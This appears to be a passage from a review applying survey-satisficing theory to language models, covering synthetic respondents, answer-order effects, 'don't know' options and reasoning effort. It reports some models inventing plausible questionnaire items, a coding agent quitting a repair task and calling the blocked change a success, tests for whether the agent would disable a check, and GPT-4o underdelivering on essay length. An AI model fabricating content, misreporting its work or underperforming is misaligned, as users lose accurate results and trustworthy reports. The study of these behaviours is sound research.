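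Answers can be over-determined and still vary widely. On six of the 15 questions, Gemini's answers varied more across personas than the real people's did. On whether most people can be trusted, the variation predictable from the persona was larger than the total variation among real people. The models' answers tended to depend most on the attribute closest in meaning to the question. For example, caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5 mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% in people's.

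This partly conflicts with the idea of one overall impression, since the models used different attributes for different questions. Both findings may hold if the choice of attributes depends on which details the persona includes. The Lithuanian profiles contained no personal values and few details that bear on attitudes, so a model might have had to use the same detail for many items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's example item, "I don't like changes", is consistent with this. In 29 of 31 models, the answers clearly followed the employee's rating of how relevant recent changes were to them, with an average correlation of −.72, compared with −.14 in people.

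Relying on a few cues could be a shortcut, or it could result from trying to guess well. Suchecki and Florès compare it to theories of judgement in which people take such shortcuts. But a model trying to predict a stranger's answer with the smallest average squared error should give the average answer of people with that profile. In the European data, these averages vary about a fifth as much as individual answers. The variance of the models' answers was 87% (Gemini) and 62% (GPT-5 mini) of the human variance. Their answers therefore varied less than people's but more than guesses that minimised squared error would.

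The same reasoning applies to midpoint answers. A person may choose 3 to avoid thinking about the question, while a model may choose it as the safest estimate when it can't tell whether the person it is playing would say 2 or 4. The follow-up audit shows that the profiles contained little information for predicting individual answers. Even a statistical formula fitted to the other 163 employees' profiles and answers improved these predictions by only 1.0% over ignoring the profile.

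The sameness does not seem to be fading in newer models. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's follow-up, the 11 newest models had a median spread across respondents of 46% of the human figure, compared with 56% for older models. This difference is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but it does not support the view that the sameness comes from a lack of ability. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that post-training may favour moderate answers.

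### Restoring the spread

The narrow range of models' ratings is at least partly a default that instructions can change. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told six models to use the whole scale, including its extremes, to vary as a real person would and not to be too agreeable or consistent. The within-respondent standard deviation rose from 0.82 to 0.99, closer to the human 1.19. Endpoint answers rose from 4% to 10%, and midpoint answers fell from 37% to 32%. But acquiescence increased slightly, and the correlations between items became no more like those in the human data, so the wider spread did not reflect better distinctions between items.

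Showing the models the complete answers of three real employees changed almost nothing. Varying the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks the next token, also had no clear effect on overall similarity to the human sample. High reasoning effort raised that similarity in three of six models and lowered it in the other three. If the models had been reasoning too little, more consistent gains would be expected, though this test did not look at uniform ratings separately. Switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English moved an item's average rating by 0.26 points, about five times as much as repeating the same request did.

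Some of the narrowness comes from turning a range of possible answers into a single number. For one employee, the decision model Jev 1.13 gave the five possible answers to "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time" probabilities of 1%, 15%, 53%, 30% and 1%. Both the most probable answer and the rounded average are 3, so the 30% chance of a 4 is lost. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instead drew an answer at random from such probabilities, the distribution of ratings on each item moved much closer to the human one in all 14 decision models. But they drew each item's answer independently, so the pattern of correlations between items became less like the human one in every model, and the score for that pattern fell by more than half in seven of them.

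Suchecki and Florès describe another approach, by Maier and colleagues (2025), that uses free-text answers. A model writes in its own words how likely it would be to buy a product, and software converts the text into a distribution of ratings by comparing it with reference statements for each scale point. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method produced realistic distributions and ranked the products almost as reliably as people do when asked twice. The improvement suggests that a model's text can contain distinctions that are lost when it is asked directly for a rating. However, the conversion spreads each text over several ratings, so it may create some of the added spread itself. The result also concerns variation across respondents on one question and doesn't show that a single respondent would differentiate better between items.

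### "Don't know"

Many studies of synthetic respondents don't offer a "don't know" option. Suchecki and Florès gave their two models only substantive options and told them to choose exactly one. The models failed to give a usable answer only 19 times out of 420,000. About 11% of the real people had given no usable answer to at least one of the same 15 questions. Without a "don't know" option, the models supply an opinion even for people who had none.

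The models may also underrepresent the people most likely to satisfice. Of the real respondents, 20.1% said they were "not at all interested" in politics, compared with 0.1% of the synthetic ones. GPT-5 mini chose "quite interested" 88.6% of the time. In surveys, people with little interest in politics give more "don't know" answers and straightline more, so a model that rarely portrays them will also rarely imitate their shortcuts.

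How often models answer "don't know" can depend on irrelevant details, such as where it appears in the list of options. In an experiment by Rupprecht and colleagues, some models gave far fewer "don't know" or invalid answers when "don't know" came first instead of last.

A "don't know" from a model is sometimes an accurate answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether models had memorised the Lithuanian questionnaire by asking them to quote its items, for instance by number. No model came close to the real wording on more than 4.7% of attempts. The GPT-5.4 and Claude models usually gave the careful answer, that they did not know, while several Gemini and open models took the effortless option and invented plausible items.

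A person who answers "don't know" when asked for their own opinion may be avoiding the work of forming one. But a model given only a few facts about an employee can't reliably tell whether that employee dislikes change, so "don't know" would often be its most accurate answer. A high rate of "don't know" in a synthetic sample is therefore evidence of satisficing only if the personas contain enough information to answer the question.

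### Long questionnaires

A model doesn't tire during a long questionnaire, but its earlier answers accumulate in the prompt and could make later ones more uniform. The Lithuanian audits can't show whether this happens, because every synthetic respondent received the items in the same order. Any difference between early and late ratings could come from the items' content.

The limited evidence available does not suggest fatigue. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave more flattering answers when it received questions in longer batches, which fatigue would not explain. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split the 68 items into three requests for one decision model, Tev1 4B, and 98% of the rounded ratings stayed the same. The share was the same when they repeated an identical request, so questionnaire length made no visible difference to this model, which answers each item separately.

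A direct test would rotate the blocks of a long questionnaire, so that each block comes early for some synthetic respondents and late for others. Researchers could then replace the model's earlier ratings with more varied ones before it answers the last block. Uniform ratings in that block should disappear if they come from copying earlier ratings, but remain if the length of the prompt makes the model less discriminating.

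## Task difficulty and model ability

Difficulty and ability are the parts of Krosnick's theory that fit language models best. Models change their answers with the order of the options mainly on questions that are hard for them, and weaker models do so more often than stronger ones. A careless respondent would behave this way, but so would a model that does the same amount of work on every question and is less sure of some answers than others.

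### Two parts of an order effect

Researchers often summarise order effects by how unevenly a model's answers are spread across the letters A, B, C and D. This measure combines how often reordering the options changes an answer with which letters those changing answers land on. Task difficulty and model ability may affect one without affecting the other. Ok and colleagues use an exact identity to separate the two.

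Ok and colleagues ask each question once for every rotation of its options (ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA), so that each option appears once at each letter. If the model keeps choosing the same option, right or wrong, its four answers are one A, one B, one C and one D. The totals for the letters can therefore become uneven only if the model changes its choice of option between rotations. When asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations, choosing heat, electrical, solar and light in turn and adding four answers to the total for A.

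Let F be the flip rate, K the number of options, f(r) the share of all answers at letter r, and g(r) the share at that letter among the questions that flip. The stable questions put exactly 1/K of their answers at every letter, so

$$f(r) = (1-F)\,\frac{1}{K} + F\,g(r)$$

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

$$f(r) - \frac{1}{K} = F\left(g(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Each letter's departure from an even share is therefore F times its departure among the flipping questions. The same must hold for the standard deviation across letters:

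$$\text{SD}(f) = F \times \text{SD}(g)$$

SD(g) is the positional skew. The table shows two invented models with the same overall spread. In both, the non-A answers on flipping questions are split evenly among the other three letters.

| | Flip rate | Share of A among flipping questions | Positional skew | Spread of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.40 | 38% | 0.075 | 0.03 |
| Model Y | 0.10 | 77% | 0.30 | 0.03 |

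X changes its answer often and has only a mild lean, while Y seldom changes its answer and usually lands on A when it does. Judged by totals alone, they would seem equally biased, because both answer A about 30% of the time. Similar mismatches occur in real models. When Ok and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the flip rate and the overall spread moved in opposite directions in about one in six of the pairs where both changes were clear. Post-training usually reduced flips, but the remaining flips sometimes leaned more heavily towards particular letters.

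### Accuracy and near ties

Ok and colleagues tested 41 released versions of open models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests with known right answers), in 446 combinations. They took the most probable letter as the answer. The flip rate fell almost consistently as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The positional skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33). Weak models thus changed their answers much more often, but the positions of the changed answers depended mostly on factors other than accuracy.

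Part of the link between flips and accuracy is arithmetic. Every question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K answers, so the flip rate can't exceed K times the error rate. A model that is right 95% of the time on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. Ok and colleagues estimated that this ceiling alone would produce a correlation of −0.76 on two-option benchmarks. The observed correlation was −0.74, so these benchmarks give no sign of a further link. Four-option benchmarks are more informative because the ceiling disappears when accuracy is 75% or lower, and in those cases the correlation was still −0.88.

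A correlation across both models and benchmarks doesn't distinguish ability from difficulty, because a low score can mean a weak model or a hard test. Ok and colleagues therefore took six benchmarks that every model had completed and compared each model's flip rate on each benchmark with its average accuracy on the other five. The correlation within a benchmark averaged −0.89. Since all the models answered the same questions, this is good evidence that ability matters.

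To study difficulty, Ok and colleagues compared questions answered by the same model. For each question, they measured the gap in probability between the two leading options in the original order. In a random pair of one flipping question and one stable question, the flipping one has the narrower gap about 85% of the time. This measure is partly circular, but the figure was still 82% on benchmarks with four or more options when they left the original order out of the flip count. It was 75% when they compared only pairs of questions that other models found about equally hard and that the model itself got both right or both wrong in the original order.

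The pattern also appeared among questions that a model got wrong in every order. In 76% of comparisons, the gap was narrower for wrong answers that moved between options than for those that stayed on one. Accuracy can't explain this difference, because it was zero for both groups. The stability of an answer depends on the gap between the options, so a model that strongly favours a wrong option will give a stable answer.

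The skew followed the option-symbol prior, which is a model's preference for certain answer letters. Ok and colleagues estimated this preference for each model from 5% of the questions. On the remaining questions, the answers that changed leaned in much the same direction as the estimated preferences (the median cosine similarity was 0.87 on four-option tests, where 1 is a perfect match). Shuffling the letters of the estimated preferences reduced the similarity to about zero. Dividing the estimated preferences out of the model's probabilities cut the skew by roughly a third but lowered the flip rate by only about 2%.

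These results also allow a rough check on satisficing. If two of four options are acceptable and a respondent takes whichever comes first, half of the answers over the four rotations will be A, regardless of where the two options stand relative to each other. With three acceptable options, the share of A rises to three-quarters. In Ok and colleagues' data, only 35% of the answers on flipping questions fell on the letter that the model's prior favoured most, and nearly all of these tests had four options. If the answers on the other flipping questions were spread evenly over the letters, taking the first acceptable option could account for at most about 40% of the flipping questions.

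A stronger objection is that effort did not vary in this experiment. Each answer came from a single forward pass, so the strong link between flips and accuracy arose without the model saving any work. Stable answers are not a sign of careful work either. When Ok and colleagues combined each order's probabilities with those from the reverse order, the answers to 16% of the questions stopped flipping, but about two in five of those answers were wrong.

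### Choices between near-equal options

Benchmark questions have right answers, whereas survey questions mostly ask for opinions or preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied a task closer to a survey question. They asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, for example one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. Each model had to reply immediately with A or B. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, meaning that its choice depended on position.

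They did this for seven open models and three kinds of pair. In the first kind, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. In the second, the portfolio with the higher return also had the higher risk. In the third, the two portfolios were worth about the same according to each model's estimated preferences. Each figure below is a share of 180 pairs, except in the last row, which pools all seven models.

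| Model | One portfolio better on both counts | Higher return for higher risk | About equal in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 14% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 15% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 16% | 39% |
| All seven models | 0% | 14% | 42% |

Position mattered more when the options were closer. Satisficing theory predicts this if a close choice counts as a difficult one, but the first column doesn't fit a literal reading of the theory. A respondent who takes the first portfolio that is good enough should sometimes accept an inferior one because it came first, but this never happened in 1,260 comparisons. Unless every inferior portfolio fell below the models' aspiration level, the models must have compared the two portfolios.

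The equal-value pairs are also a poor test of effort because more work could not have led to a better choice. Buchanan and Foster included pairs of identical portfolios too, which left nothing to work out. On average, Llama 3.1 8B put 58% of its probability on one of the labels, and the 70B version put 87% on one. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same label almost every time for a given pair.

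A simple equation describes these choices without mentioning effort. Buchanan and Foster model the log odds of choosing A over B as

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \alpha + \kappa\,(V_A - V_B)$$

where V is the value of a portfolio, κ is how strongly the model responds to value, and α is a bonus for being listed first as A. Position decides the choice when the bonus outweighs the difference in value, that is, when κ times the difference is smaller than α. Their estimates for Llama 3.1 70B are α = 0.59 and κ = 0.162, with V in percentage points of return. Being first is then worth about 3.6 points, so position should decide any choice in which the portfolios differ by less than that.

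The equation also suggests why the larger Llama model was no less affected by position than the 8B model. Its κ was about four times as large, which should reduce the effect, but its position bonus was more than three times as large, which nearly cancels the reduction. In the Qwen family, the larger model did better than the smaller one on both trade-offs and equal-value pairs. Model size therefore does not reliably predict position effects, even within one task.

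However, the bonus isn't constant. If it were, position would decide every choice between exactly equal portfolios, but position decided only 42% of the choices between nearly equal ones. In several models the bonus varied with how close the choice was. In Qwen 3 8B it changed direction, from an advantage for the first option of 0.30 in log odds on one set of portfolio pairs to a disadvantage of about 1 on another. The equation is a reasonable summary of why near ties are vulnerable, but it doesn't specify what determines the bonus on a given question.

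Training can remove most of the bonus without making the model use more computation when it answers. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with a penalty for treating identical portfolios differently. Afterwards, the copies split their probability almost evenly between the two labels and still answered with a single token.

### Reordering the LSAT

The clearest contrast between strong and weak models comes from a test of reasoning models, which write out a chain-of-thought before answering. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 five-option questions from the American Law School Admission Test. Each model answered every question twice, once with the options in their original order and once with them randomly shuffled. In the six larger models, 0.5% to 6.2% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In two small models trained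 to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, 25% and 30% did. Ku did not count switches from one wrong option to another, so the total share of answers that changed must be higher, most of all in the small models.

As in Ok and colleagues' data, high accuracy in both orders limits how many answers can change between them. The table therefore adds a calculation from Ku's counts that covers only the questions a model missed at least once in the two attempts.

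| Model | Accuracy, original order | Changed, of all questions | Changed, of questions missed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 0.7% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 1.1% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 2.4% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 3.1% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 6.2% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 25.0% | 51% |
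| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 29.7% | 51% |

In the last column, the small models fall in the middle of the range, so their answers do not look unusually unstable on the questions they can miss. The figures for the best models rest on few questions, however (GPT-5 missed only 15 at least once). The small models miss many more questions, so the strong and weak models in this test differ mostly in how many questions are hard for them.

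Shuffling may not have caused most of the changes in the small models' answers. When Ku sampled five answers to each question without changing the order of the options, the two small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% and 45% of the questions, compared with 89% to 95% for the larger models. Ku concludes that the changes were random and not due to position, partly because gains and losses nearly balanced. In the 7B model, 150 answers went from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right. That balance is weak evidence, because a model that favours A will gain when the shuffle moves a right answer to A and lose about as often when it moves one away. The distribution of chosen letters is stronger evidence, since Ku found no significant departure from an even split.

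Ok and colleagues had the same problem with three closed OpenAI models, which can answer an identical prompt differently. Over four rotations, GPT-6 Luna's answers flipped on 34% of questions, GPT-5.6 Terra's on 12% and GPT-6.1 Sol's on 4%. But repeating the same order changed 16.8% of Luna's answers, while using a different order changed 21.0%. For the other two models, reordering changed hardly any more answers than repetition did. The flip rates alone would have greatly overstated how sensitive these models are to order.

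### A question is hard for a particular model

Survey researchers such as Holbrook and colleagues can call a question difficult if it has long sentences or words, because these trouble most people. For language models, difficulty seems to depend much more on the individual model.

Khan and colleagues put 1,200 questions from four benchmarks to two small models from the same family, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B. They presented the options in eight orders and calculated how often each question's answer differed between orders. Questions that were unstable in one model were only slightly more likely to be unstable in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Rounding a model's weights to four bits also changed which questions were unstable. The correlation between instability before and after rounding was 0.20 for the 0.6B model and 0.64 for the 1.7B model, which lost less accuracy.

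The rounding also changes a model's ability without changing its training or the questions, which comparisons between small and large models can't do. Khan and colleagues asked whether the damaged models flipped more than expected from their lower accuracy. As a baseline, they replaced enough of the original model's answers with random options to match the damaged model's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rounded | Answers that differ between two orders, original | Same, rounded | Baseline prediction |
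|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 49% | 35% | 42% | 64% | 69% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67% | 62% | 28% | 34% | 39% |

Both damaged models flipped more than before, but less than the baseline predicted. Lost accuracy is therefore enough to account for the rise in flips, although the baseline is crude because it treats errors as random, when real errors tend to repeat across option orders. Lost accuracy could not account for the stronger lean towards one letter that Khan and colleagues found in both models. Here too, ability mainly affects how often the answer changes, and the lean has other causes.

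The experiment also appears to contradict Krosnick's view that difficulty matters most for the least able. Khan and colleagues sorted the questions by how far apart the original model's two leading options were. In the original 0.6B model, 72% of pairs of answers differed on the closest questions and almost none on the clearest. In the rounded model, the figures were 79% and 51%. The gap fell from 72 percentage points to 28, so difficulty had less effect after rounding had reduced the model's ability.

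The weaker relation in the rounded models is probably an artefact. Khan and colleagues defined the close questions by the original model's probabilities, so the relation had to be strongest in that model and weaker in any altered copy. In the 1.7B model, the closest questions even became more stable after rounding (from 70% to 59%). Damage from rounding would not easily explain this. Most likely, many of these questions were no longer the closest ones for the rounded model.

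Size is not an adequate measure of a model's ability. In Li's results, flip rates fell from the smallest Llama model to the largest, but in Rupprecht and colleagues' survey experiment, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters was about as stable under reversal as Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### An interaction without effort

Researchers who study people treat an interaction between difficulty and ability as strong support for Krosnick's formula. In language models it would be weaker evidence, because uncertainty alone can produce it. Buchanan and Foster's equation shows how. Think of κ as ability, meaning how strongly the model responds to the content of the options, and of the difference in value as how easy the question is. Position decides the choice when

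$$\frac{\alpha}{\kappa\,|V_A - V_B|} > 1$$

The denominator multiplies the ease of the question by the ability of the model. A smaller difference makes the question more difficult, so the formula divides difficulty by ability, as Krosnick's does, but it does not include motivation.

Suppose two models both have a position bonus α of 1, but κ is 1 for the stronger model and 0.5 for the weaker one. The difference between the options is spread evenly from 0 to 10 on easy questions and from 0 to 5 on hard ones. Position determines the stronger model's answer whenever the difference is below 1, which is the case for 10% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. It determines the weaker model's answer whenever the difference is below 2.

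| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Abler model | 10% | 20% |
| Weaker model | 20% | 40% |

This is the multiplicative pattern that Krosnick's formula implies, yet both models respond to every question in full and neither saves any work.

The real data don't show a consistent interaction between task difficulty and model ability. Buchanan and Foster's results allow a small test if trade-offs count as the easier choices and equal-value pairs as the harder ones. In the Qwen family, the share of choices decided by position was higher for the harder choices than for the easier ones, by 33 points in the smaller model and 23 in the larger, as Krosnick would expect. In the Llama family, the increase was 23 points in the smaller model and 44 in the larger, which is the opposite pattern. Two families are too few to establish whether the interaction exists, and size may not be a good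 measure of ability at this task.

### Separating the explanations

A better experiment would give the same easy and hard questions to models of different ability. It should measure ability with other tests, as in Ok and colleagues' comparison across benchmarks, and difficulty with something other than the tested model's own answers. It should also ask each question twice with the options in the same order, to show how much answers vary when nothing changes. The interaction between ability and difficulty should be calculated in both percentage points and logarithms. On four-option questions, two random answers differ 75% of the time, so a weak model that already changes its answer on many easy questions has little room to do so more often on hard ones.

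That design would separate difficulty from ability, but not satisficing from uncertainty. To separate the latter two, researchers have to vary how much work a question needs without changing how close the options are. For example, they could ask a model which of two train journeys is cheaper, when one costs €40 and the other €50. The easy version would give the totals, and the hard version would list five fares for each journey, which the model has to add up.

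If position matters only because the model is unsure, it should matter equally in both versions whenever the model is equally sure which journey is cheaper. Researchers can measure how sure the model is by averaging the log odds for one journey over both orders, which largely cancels the position bonus. Satisficing theory instead predicts a larger position effect in the version that requires addition, especially in weaker models, because a shortcut saves work there.

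A shortcut saves reasoning only if the model can vary how much it writes. Comparing only answers given with equal confidence could also hide part of the effect, since a model may be unsure because it skipped adding up the fares. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording the written reasoning and checking whether the model added up the fares for both journeys before it chose.

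## Motivation and reasoning effort

According to Krosnick, people satisfice partly because answering carefully takes work and they see little reason to do it. For language models, this raises the separate questions of whether a reason to try harder, such as a promised reward, leads a model to do more work, and whether more work removes the signatures of satisficing.

### Reported motivation

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study of the first question, *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1,305 tasks as varied as explaining code and counting to a billion. The models rated their motivation to do each task from 0 to 100 and did the task in a separate session. GPT-4o then graded the results on seven criteria, including effort. Nahum and colleagues also used the number of tokens in each answer as a rough measure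 of effort, citing Krosnick's 1991 article in support.

The ratings were stable, and two ratings of the same task correlated at .88 on average. They also correlated with behaviour, at .33 with the overall grade and .18 with length. But part of this link may come from the choice of tasks. The list included 169 physical tasks, which no chatbot can do, and 70 that a model should refuse on legal or ethical grounds. When models explained their lowest ratings, they often said the task was illegal or beyond them. A task that a model can't or won't do will tend to get a low rating and a poor grade, whatever the model's motivation.

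In the experimental part of the study, Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the tasks the same and adding one of ten sentences at the start. One promised $1,000 for success. Another said that the task was probably too difficult and that trying hard was pointless. When a model had to pick one of two tasks, it chose the one with the promised money 81% of the time and the "pointless" one 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% when neither task had such a sentence.

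The two discouraging sentences led to shorter and worse answers in all five models. The encouraging ones raised the models' reported motivation, but their effects on effort and quality varied by model. In four of the five models, a threat to take money away worked better than a promise to pay.

This asymmetry could mean that the models were already working about as hard as they could, or that they were following instructions, since telling a model that there is no point in trying hard is close to telling it not to try. The study can't separate these explanations. None of the five models reasons at length before answering by default, so the token counts measure how much a model wrote for the user rather than how much it worked out before settling on an answer.

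### Rewards, threats and appeals

A stricter test is to offer a model something it has already shown it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose repeatedly between two outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. They used the choices to estimate how each model ranked the outcomes, and the rankings predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. In one version, the model had ranked this outcome high, and in the other, low.

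Three model judges compared the two texts without seeing what the sponsor had promised. Excluding ties, they preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Zhou and Ackerman also tried a direct exhortation, stressing the importance of the competition and how well the model had to perform. The judges preferred the text written with the exhortation 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore write better, at least by the judges' standards, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred didn't lead them to.

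The sponsor affected what the models wrote. When success would fund a harmful cause, the judges preferred the models' text to text written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals before this comparison. They had also picked causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so the models may have partly refused the task rather than weighed the outcome.

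This is a serious problem for the view that models have something like motivation. In Krosnick's theory, respondents work harder when the outcome matters to them. These models had consistent preferences between outcomes, but the preferences did not affect their work. A defender could reply that the outcomes were imaginary, and that a person might not write a better essay for an imaginary donation either. The judges' verdicts are also an imperfect measure of effort, because the judges tended to favour longer texts and the reports on technical failures were 66 words longer on average with the exhortation.

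In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight simple tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Promising payment for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy, and neither did telling the models to behave like human participants. However, the design left little room for an effect. Without any incentive, the models solved addition 100% of the time and three other tasks at least 90% of the time. Where a model's reasoning was adjustable, Belotti and colleagues had already set it to "high". They also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, and counted anything longer as wrong, so thinking longer in response to the money could have lowered a model's score.

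Emotional appeals seem to have small effects at best. Rupprecht and colleagues used such an appeal in one version of their questions, adding that the survey is important to "my research". *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that human-written encouragement raised accuracy by 2.2%, while angry additions lowered it by 0.1%. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), fixed emotional openings also produced small average shifts, which varied with the task, the model and the emotion. Choosing a different emotion for each question gave more reliable gains. If the openings worked by making a model care more, it is hard to see why the best emotion should change from one question to the next.

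*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports significant benefits from threats in 176 of 3,390 responses (5.2%) and harm in about a third of the conditions. The largest benefits were in measures such as response length and formal vocabulary, which make an answer look more thorough but are weak evidence of more careful work. Significance tests normally compare groups, so it is unclear what a significant effect in a single response means.

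Plain requests for thoroughness can have much larger effects. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay and got 326 words. With an extra instruction to be exhaustive, it wrote 988. The comparison uses only one essay prompt, and the temperature was also higher in the second condition, so the size of the difference means little. On a prompt that asked for a list, the extra instruction made GPT-4o's answer slightly shorter. Still, the essay shows a model doing less than it could, which satisficing requires and experiments with single-token answers can't show.

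### Giving up on long tasks

According to satisficing theory, people hold back effort when a task demands a lot of it. A 2026 experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a programming model from Alibaba, comes closest to showing this in a language model. The model had to set up an automatic check that blocks saving while the code contains certain errors, then add a file to a small software package and save the change. The experimenters told it to fix any errors that came up. They planted 10, 51 or 258 errors and ran each version 100 times.

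| Errors in the package | Runs that quit without saving | Of those, runs that had edited nothing | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 (2%) | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 (78%) | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 (93%) | 17 |

In runs where the model quit, it had nearly always attempted some repairs when there were 10 errors, but almost never when there were 258. In those longer tasks, it ran the check, got a long list of errors and stopped. The experimenters had expected it to cheat more as the work grew, for instance by switching off the check, but they detected no increase.

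They then added a sentence about grading to the version with 258 errors. The model began real repairs in 1 of 100 runs when told that only a complete repair would earn credit, and in 41 when told that credit would be proportional to the number of errors fixed. No run completed the repair, and 18 of the partial-credit runs reached the 100-step limit while still making repairs.

The model's response to the grading rule looks much more like a response to incentives than anything in the experiments with money or threats. Under all-or-nothing grading, fixing a few errors earns nothing unless the model fixes all 258, whereas with partial credit every repair adds to the score. A person paid under these two rules might well behave as the model did.

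A simpler possible explanation is that the model took the existing errors to be outside its task. In runs where it quit, it sometimes described the blocked change as a success because the block showed that the check worked. The sentence about partial credit makes clear that the task is to repair those errors, so it gives information as well as an incentive. To separate these effects, experimenters could say that partial repairs are useful without mentioning credit. If that produced as many repairs, the grading would not be needed to explain the change in behavior. The experiment also involved only one model, which does not write out reasoning before it acts, so there is no record of how it decided to stop.

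### Does reasoning remove the signatures?

The second question has a clearer answer, at least for order effects. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models about 14,000 questions from a standard exam four times each, with the correct answer at A, B, C and then D. If position doesn't matter, a model should be equally accurate each time. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's accuracy at its best and worst letters. The models either answered at once or were prompted to reason step by step, and in half of the tests the prompt also contained five worked examples.

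| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Direct answer, five examples | With reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
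| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Without examples, reasoning narrowed the gap in six of the eight models, made no difference in GPT-5.2, and widened the gap in DeepSeek-V3.2. With examples, reasoning narrowed the gap in every model except GPT-5.2, where it grew from 2.2 points to 8.1. These differences are too large to be sampling noise, since with so many questions chance would usually produce a gap of less than a point.

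Higher accuracy could explain some of the improvement, since it leaves less room for a gap, just as it limits the flip rate. Li and colleagues also kept the letters in alphabetical order, so their test doesn't separate a preference for "A" from a preference for the first position.

The gap was sometimes large even with reasoning. Li and colleagues repeated the test in four other languages, with reasoning but without examples. The gap was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese, 29.5 for Qwen3 32B in Arabic, and 27.5 for Qwen3 30B in Japanese. These samples were about a tenth the size of the original ones, but chance would account for only about two points. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in every language. Li and colleagues did not run the direct-answer version in these languages, so it isn't clear whether reasoning had reduced the gaps.

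They also tested reasoning models, which they call "thinking" models and describe as nearly immune to position. The claim rests on two models from one developer. DeepSeek-V3.2 spread its answers more evenly across the letters in thinking mode. DeepSeek-V4 already spread its answers so evenly that there was little to improve, and thinking made it slightly less accurate, so an even spread does not always mean better answers.

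Other experiments also found that reasoning reduced response biases, but by very different amounts. It removed most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias against answering "yes" in Huang's moral dilemmas, but only slightly reduced GPT-3.5's sensitivity to answer letters in Zheng and colleagues' tests. There is less evidence on uniform ratings. In the Lithuanian audit, high reasoning effort made three of six models more similar to the human sample and three less similar.

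Satisficing theory predicts that more effort will weaken the signatures of satisficing, and for order effects it usually does. But reasoning should also help a model that is unsure of the answer or has read the options unevenly. In a separate test, where the model had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when thinking. Without thinking, the model had failed to compare conflicting documents in 38% of these cases and had missed the most relevant document in 28%. Carelessness could explain these mistakes, but so could having only a single pass in which to compare the documents.

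### Persistence on hard problems

Models that reason in writing can vary in how long they reason, so they allow a more direct test of whether effort falls when a task is demanding. Their reasoning traces are longer on problems that take people longer, which seems at first to be evidence against such a fall. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed this pattern at both low and high effort, with correlations of .34 and .30 across 160 problems.

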